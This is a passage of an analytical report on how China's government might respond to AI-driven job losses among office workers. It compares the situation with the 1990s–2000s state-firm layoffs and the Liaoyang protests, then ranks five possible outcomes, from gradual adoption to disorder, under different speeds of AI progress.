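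Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) says they agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". Bessent said the next day that they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is broader than Xi's 2024 understanding with President Biden, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. It is also harder to check, because an inspector can count missiles but can't easily tell whether an officer considered a target or just approved whatever the software suggested.

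Trump and Xi held hands and hugged briefly at their summit in Shenzhen but reached no settlement on AI chips or export controls, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect new American curbs on AI chips to test the improvement in relations. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

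## Which outcomes are plausible, and what is the evidence for each?

If AI keeps displacing mainly junior office workers, China will most likely adopt it gradually, make dismissals harder, raise benefits a little and increase policing. A large expansion of welfare is less likely, and widespread disorder less likely still. This order could change if AI became able to do most jobs within a few years, because Beijing would then probably have to pay enormous numbers of people or hold the technology back.

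### The layoffs at state firms

The closest precedent is China's closure and sale of loss-making state firms from the mid-1990s to the early 2000s, partly to prepare for joining the World Trade Organization in December 2001. The State Council Information Office's *China's Employment Situation and Policies* (2004) reports that state firms laid off 28.18 million people between 1998 and 2003. That figure excludes layoffs before 1998 and those at urban "collective" firms. Political scientist Dorothy Solinger's *China's Old Working Class* (2022) cites a World Bank finding that employment in state and collective firms fell from 145 million in 1994 to 72 million in 2006. Some of those 73 million must have retired or left by choice, so the number forced out of their jobs was probably between 28 million and 73 million.

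On paper, laid-off workers had fairly good support. They could draw a living allowance from a re-employment centre for up to three years, then unemployment insurance for up to two, then the minimum living allowance if their family was poor enough. According to China Daily's *Promoting Re-employment* (2004), the local government, the firm and social insurance funds each generally paid a third of the centres' costs. The central government put in 73.1 billion yuan over six years, or about 0.1 percent of GDP a year. That was about 2,600 yuan for each person laid off, less than four months of average urban income in 2003.

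Many people got much less than the rules entitled them to, because bankrupt firms couldn't pay their one-third share. In 2000 two men from a shoe factory in Wuhan told Solinger that four-fifths of their 300 former colleagues had received nothing in ten years.

The government reported that nearly 19 million of the 24 million people who registered at the centres found new jobs, whereas Solinger's *The Precarity of Layoffs and State Compensation* says the re-employment rate fell below 20 percent within a few years. The figures may measure different things, since the official one adds up six years and probably counts any job, however poor. A survey of five large cities at the end of 2001 gives some independent evidence. Giles, Park and Cai (2003), in *How has Economic Restructuring Affected China's Urban Workers?*, found double-digit unemployment in all five, with older workers and women hit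 hardest. The official urban rate, which counted only people who had registered as unemployed, was still just 4.3 percent in 2003. (The third economist is Cai Fang, who now wants unconditional support for people whom AI displaces.)

Shanghai introduced the minimum living allowance as a small city programme in 1993, after the city's leaders saw protests over job losses in the north-east. The central government extended it to every city in 1999. Protests continued in 2001, so Premier Zhu Rongji sent about 800,000 officials to find out how laid-off workers were living, then ordered a huge expansion of the allowance. The figures up to 2009 come from Solinger's *Manipulating China's “Minimum Livelihood Guarantee”*.

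| Year | Urban recipients (millions) | Urban spending (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| 2000 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| 2001 | 11.7 | 5.4 |
| 2002 | 20.6 | 10.9 |
| 2003 | 22.5 | 15.1 |
| 2009 | 23.5 | 48.2 |
| 2019 | 8.6 | not given |

The number of recipients rose more than sixfold in two years, but the payments were small. In 2003 they averaged about 56 yuan a month per person, or 8 percent of average urban income. Even the full local standard averaged only 154 yuan a month in June 2005, according to China Labour Bulletin's *Subsistence living for millions of former state workers*. The average urban worker earned 1,335 yuan a month in 2004.

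### How the Party handled the protests

The protests peaked in the north-east in March 2002. *The Liaoyang Protest Movement of 2002-03* (2003), by the Hong Kong labour rights group China Labour Bulletin, follows the workers of a metal plant in Liaoyang. The plant's director had not paid into the pension and medical funds for years. When the plant went bankrupt, it offered most workers 600 yuan for each year of service, but over 3,000 ended up with no job, months of unpaid wages and at most 182 yuan a month. That March, the city's former mayor said on television that every unemployed worker was getting 280 yuan.

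Several thousand people marched on 11 March, and a week later the foreign press counted 30,000 from factories across the city. At least 50,000 protested in Daqing, an oil city further north. Human Rights Watch (2002) reported that the demonstrations lasted longer than any since 1989.

Officials in Liaoyang met the workers' representatives, promised money for unpaid wages and said they would arrest nobody. Five days later the police secretly detained one of the leaders. A court later sentenced two of the leaders to seven and four years in prison. In Daqing, the oil company failed to pay current employees their March bonuses and blamed the protesters. The protests there had faded by July, after police arrested most of the leaders, according to China Labour Bulletin.

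Human Rights Watch describes the approach as a mix of limited force and limited payouts, and thinks it worked partly because laid-off workers had no production to stop. The authorities could usually wait them out, but treated people who organised inside working factories much more harshly, because a strike could have spread.

### How job losses from AI would differ

In the 1990s the government decided which firms to close and when. It has less control over job losses from AI, because thousands of private companies decide for themselves whether to replace a translator or stop hiring junior programmers. State firms laid off an average of 4.7 million people a year between 1998 and 2003. Private employers could cut jobs faster than that if the software were good enough, or so gradually that nobody noticed until several years of graduates had failed to find work.

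Most of the workers state firms laid off were over 35 and had little education, often because the Cultural Revolution had closed their schools. They lived near one another and had the same employer to blame. AI mainly threatens the office jobs of young, educated people. Chinese households spend 17.1 percent of their income on education, which ChinaTalk calls the highest share in the world, and most parents expected that education to lead to an office job. Young graduates are better at writing and organising online than the Liaoyang metalworkers were, but they are scattered, and those who were never hired have no workplace to protest outside.

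Growth elsewhere in the economy may be the biggest difference between the earlier state layoffs and job losses from AI. Between 1990 and 2003 state employers shed 34.7 million jobs, while private firms and the self-employed in cities added 36 million. China Labour Bulletin reports that the number of private enterprises tripled between 1996 and 2001. Most of the new jobs probably went to younger people, but they let a laid-off worker's children support the family. Before adjusting for inflation, the economy doubled in size between 1999 and 2005, but at last year's growth rate of almost 4 percent it would take about 18 years to double again.

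The government has also used up one of the options it had then. According to a comment on Sheehan's essay, the government expanded university places very quickly from 1999, which kept young people out of the job market while their parents looked for work. China now has a record number of graduates, so expanding universities again would mostly postpone the problem.

But China is much richer now. If the central government spent the same share of GDP on laid-off workers as it did then, it would spend about 150 billion yuan a year, half of what it set aside for trade-in discounts in 2025.

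### How fast can Beijing change course?

The end of zero-Covid shows that the leadership can drop a major policy in weeks. Xi defended the policy at the Party congress in October 2022. After the protests that November, the government let people with mild infections stay at home and dropped most testing rules on 7 December, then ended quarantine for arriving travellers on 8 January. The protests were only one cause, since the virus was already spreading faster than officials could contain it and mass testing was draining local budgets.

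Xi's public commitment to a policy, including his opposition to "welfarism", is therefore weaker evidence about the future than it looks. But ending lockdowns meant stopping something expensive. A welfare system needs money, lists of recipients and staff to check them, and officials can't create those in two weeks. The end of lockdowns is more comparable to a sudden halt to some uses of AI, such as robotaxis.

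The reversal was also badly prepared. Pharmacies ran out of fever medicine, and many old people hadn't had a booster. Sheehan adds that the promised recovery never fully reached ordinary wage earners. If the leadership waits as long before it changes its mind about AI and jobs, the new policy could be just as hurried.

### Five outcomes

The five outcomes below overlap, because the government will almost certainly use some policing and some benefits whatever happens. They differ in which response it relies on most. The table lists signs that would help distinguish them by 2030.

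| Outcome | Signs by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Gradual adoption, job protection and modest transfers | Job-risk assessments become compulsory, with published thresholds. The residents' pension keeps rising by about 20 yuan a year. |
| Stronger control, little new redistribution | Unemployment rises, but fewer than 40 million people still get the minimum living allowance. The government stops publishing youth unemployment again. |
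| Large expansion of welfare | Unemployment benefits reach people who never paid in. Beijing introduces a nationwide property tax or makes many more people pay income tax. |
| Adoption slowed to protect jobs | A province sets a figure for the minimum share of human work. Officials miss or redefine the 90 percent target for AI adoption. |
| Disorder | Jobless graduates in several cities protest for weeks with the same demands. Local governments pay police and teachers late. |

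### Gradual adoption with some job protection

In one plausible outcome, companies would use AI mainly to avoid hiring, courts would make dismissals expensive, and benefits would rise a little each year. Retirement would absorb some of the job losses because the working-age population is shrinking. This is close to current policy. Sheehan expects retraining, some steering of AI towards uses that need workers, and friction that slows layoffs, but no welfare state. He thinks this plan relies heavily on the friction.

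ChinaTalk describes how such protection tends to develop. People in one industry complain, state media take up the complaint, courts rule on a few cases, and regulators then write rules. For instance, state media were enthusiastic about AI companions until a scandal over sexual content on one platform, and in 2026 the government limited how minors may use them. Officials can handle job losses this way as long as they come one occupation at a time.

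*The 2028 Chinese Intelligence Crisis*, a satire by the venture capitalist Bob Chen (2026), makes a case for a mild outcome. It responds to a February 2026 scenario from the American firm Citrini Research, in which AI layoffs wreck the US economy by 2028. In Chen's scenario, American unemployment reaches 10.2 percent while China is barely affected. Chinese officials still hold meetings that nobody records, so AI has nothing to read. Companies insist on custom-built software, which leaves few standard products for AI to replace, and the big apps block one another's AI agents. Chen told ChinaTalk that there is truth in his picture of the public sector.

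Chen's argument depends heavily on how he counts office workers. He puts those in competitive private firms and demanding jobs at about 30 million, or roughly 4 percent of employment. But if 72 percent of Chinese workers must be physically present to do their jobs, as ChinaTalk estimates, the other 28 percent is about 200 million people. Around 50 million people are on government payrolls of some kind, so Chen's count still omits perhaps 100 million desk workers, many of them in small companies with simple tasks. His scenario also mostly ignores the harm an American slump would do to Chinese exporters.

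His point about friction is still good, because a company can't automate work that exists only in conversations. But the Communist Youth League's heavy use of DeepSeek suggests that friction fades.

This outcome would leave China roughly where it is in the AI race. Its developers would still be short of chips, and its companies would adopt AI steadily but more slowly than they could. Young people looking for a first job would lose the most.

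### Stronger control with little new redistribution

The party-state could instead treat job losses mainly as a security problem. Police would find organisers early, employers would settle with the angriest groups, and everyone else would have to rely on savings, family and gig work.

Liaoyang is good evidence that the Party knows how to do this, and it had far weaker surveillance then. The later decline of the minimum living allowance is more troubling. The number of urban recipients fell by almost two-thirds between 2009 and 2019, and the average urban standard fell from 22 percent of average income in 2002 to 15 percent in 2017. Officials said there were fewer recipients because former workers had started to draw pensions. Solinger thinks the government lost interest once the protesters had gone quiet, and cites a survey of 16,000 households in five provinces which found that new pensions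 couldn't fully explain the fall. Both explanations could be partly right, but either way the cuts came when laid-off workers were no longer a threat. Xu Xu's finding that welfare spending grew more slowly in counties with better police databases fits this pattern.

Control alone may not be enough. In 2002 the Party expanded benefits and arrested protest leaders at the same time, so nobody knows whether the arrests would have worked without the money. The police still work through a divided bureaucracy, and RAND's researchers think AI only works around those divisions. The thousands of small protests in 2025 also suggest that control has limits.

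The effects on the AI race are mixed. Police contracts would help companies that make surveillance software, but developers can't train better models on chips that are being used to analyse street video. Without a better safety net, weak consumer spending would also continue to hold back the companies that AI is supposed to help.

### A large expansion of welfare

A large expansion would mean new benefits worth at least 2 or 3 percent of GDP a year. It could follow job losses among graduates with influential parents, or a slump so deep that the leadership decided households had to spend more. Profits from AI could pay for part of it.

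The strongest evidence for this outcome is how quickly the allowance grew after 2000, and the reason it grew applies to AI too. Soon after the programme became national, a civil affairs official said it would help the reform of state firms proceed without incident. A government that wanted companies to automate quickly could likewise pay displaced workers so that they didn't obstruct the change.

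But the Party calmed the protests with very small sums. The whole urban allowance came to about 0.09 percent of GDP in 2002, even after its large expansion, while anti-poverty programmes in Latin America cost between 0.5 and 1 percent of GDP at around that time. Officials who remember this may see no need to spend much more. China's weak income tax and indebted local governments would also make a permanent expansion harder, though not a temporary one.

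Welfare on this scale would compete with chip factories and research for government money. It could still improve China's position by reducing resistance to automation. If adopting AI matters as much as having the best models, this outcome may help China most in the long run.

### Slower adoption to protect jobs

Beijing could decide that keeping some jobs matters more than the productivity gained by automating them. It would refuse permits for robotaxis, set minimum numbers of human staff and tell state firms to keep all their workers. The freeze on Baidu's expansion after the Wuhan dispute is a small example, and the October 2026 guidelines already ask officials to be careful in labour-intensive industries.

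The state-firm layoffs count against this outcome. Leaders believed there was no alternative to restructuring and continued through years of protest. If today's leaders see AI as equally necessary, they will probably push ahead too, again using payments and policing to manage protest. But fast growth absorbed some of the laid-off workers then, and today's leaders don't have that growth, so delay may look more attractive now.

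Slowing adoption everywhere would also be difficult, because officials can't easily stop an accountant from using a chatbot to do a colleague's work as well as her own.

China would lose ground in adopting AI, particularly in driverless vehicles and robots, which improve with use. Frontier research would suffer less, since training a model doesn't require anyone to lose a job. In Chen's satire, China adopts AI slowly at home but still sells huge amounts of cheap AI services abroad. This is possible, but China would need many more chips than it has now.

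### Disorder

Scott Singer, in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, describes two ways AI Plus could go wrong. The plan could disappoint because local governments are short of cash, waste money competing with one another or run into technical problems. Or it could work so well that disruption spreads faster than the state can manage. He sees graduates with prestigious science and engineering degrees as the more acute threat in the short term. Someone who chooses a degree at 18 may find that the field has changed completely by the time they are 22.

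Singer suggests that each percentage point of growth from AI could bring a matching rise in social disruption. That relationship seems too simple, because software that replaces a call centre may add little to growth and still put hundreds of people out of work.

A rough calculation suggests that money wouldn't be the first constraint nationally. Suppose half of Chen's 30 million private office workers lost their jobs over three years. That would be 5 million a year, about the same rate as the state-firm layoffs. Paying all 15 million of them 3,000 yuan a month would cost 540 billion yuan a year, or 0.4 percent of GDP. Beijing could easily borrow that much. But it might not decide to pay in time, and the counties and cities that would have to find these workers might already be behind on their own bills.

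The record also suggests that economic protest rarely spreads. Even in 2002, when tens of thousands protested in two cities of the same region, workers didn't form a national movement. Office workers may be harder to unite. Selena Guo, a researcher at the advisory firm China Policy, told ChinaTalk that fear of AI makes people try to outdo their colleagues, for instance by learning a new tool first. The main counterexample is the protests of November 2022, which spread because the lockdowns affected almost everyone at once. Protests over AI job losses would spread like that only if the losses were similarly widespread and sudden, or if a single shocking case came to represent them all.

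Disorder would badly damage China's position in the AI race. Leaders would probably suspend the most visible uses of AI, as abruptly as they ended the Covid lockdowns, and investors would leave. The security services might still get all the computing power they request.

### What if AI moves much faster, or much more slowly?

The best-known fast scenario is *AI 2027*, published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In its version of 2026, China is falling behind because it lacks computing power, so it sends all the new AI chips it makes or smuggles to a single site. The site holds about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power, roughly as much as one top American developer. A fictional company called DeepCent leads the Chinese effort. In 2027 the leading American developer automates programming, and research speeds up sharply.

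The scenario was right about the chip shortage and the smuggling, but Beijing hasn't pooled the country's chips. In 2026 it still let provinces and rival companies divide them up, and the best Chinese models came from several developers. A site of that size would also have needed nearly all the chips China had. Rhodium Group projects that in 2027 American computing power will be 7 to 12 times what Chinese companies can use, including what they rent abroad. That would put China's share of the world total at 8 to 13 percent at most.

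*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own forecasts, found that progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that rate, a step the AI 2027 scenario puts two years away would take about three. The review covers only 2025, and a delay of this size wouldn't give Beijing much more time to build a welfare system.

Pooling chips would also affect workers. Chips can't run software for factories and offices while they are training one giant model, so if China raced for the frontier, as in the *AI 2027* scenario, it might automate its economy more slowly, at least until the model was finished.

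If AI and robots nonetheless became able to do most jobs within a few years, and half of China's 740 million workers lost theirs, paying each of them the urban living allowance of 832 yuan a month would cost 3.7 trillion yuan a year, or 2.6 percent of today's GDP. Paying 3,000 yuan a month would cost 13.3 trillion, or three-quarters of all current tax revenue, while revenue from taxes on wages and spending would be collapsing. The government would need to take a large share of the income from AI and robots. It could afford the smaller payment and would have little choice but to make it, because people without wages or savings can't wait as the Liaoyang workers had to. The most likely result would be very low payments to very many people, together with heavy policing and bans on automating some jobs.

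If the same change took decades, Beijing would have time to raise taxes and pensions, and retirement would hide many of the job losses. But millions of people might never lose their jobs at once, so the leadership might never feel it had to respond. The minimum living allowance grew fastest while workers were protesting, and shrank in the cities after the protests ended. A slow transition could therefore be safer for the Party and still leave many displaced people with very little.

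The table ranks the outcomes from most likely (1) to least likely (5) on this evidence. Neighbouring ranks are close.

| Outcome | By 2030, at roughly today's pace | AI can do most jobs within a few years | AI takes decades to do most jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual adoption, job protection and modest transfers | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Stronger control, little new redistribution | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Adoption slowed to protect jobs | 3 | 2 | 4 |
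| Large expansion of welfare | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Disorder | 5 | 3 | 5 |

Disorder becomes more likely in the fast case, mainly because the government would have to get several things right at once, including finding hundreds of millions of people and paying them on time. Slower adoption also becomes more likely, because it is the only response Beijing could order overnight. But a slowdown would be much harder to sustain if American companies were automating at full speed, unless the United States had run into the same trouble first.
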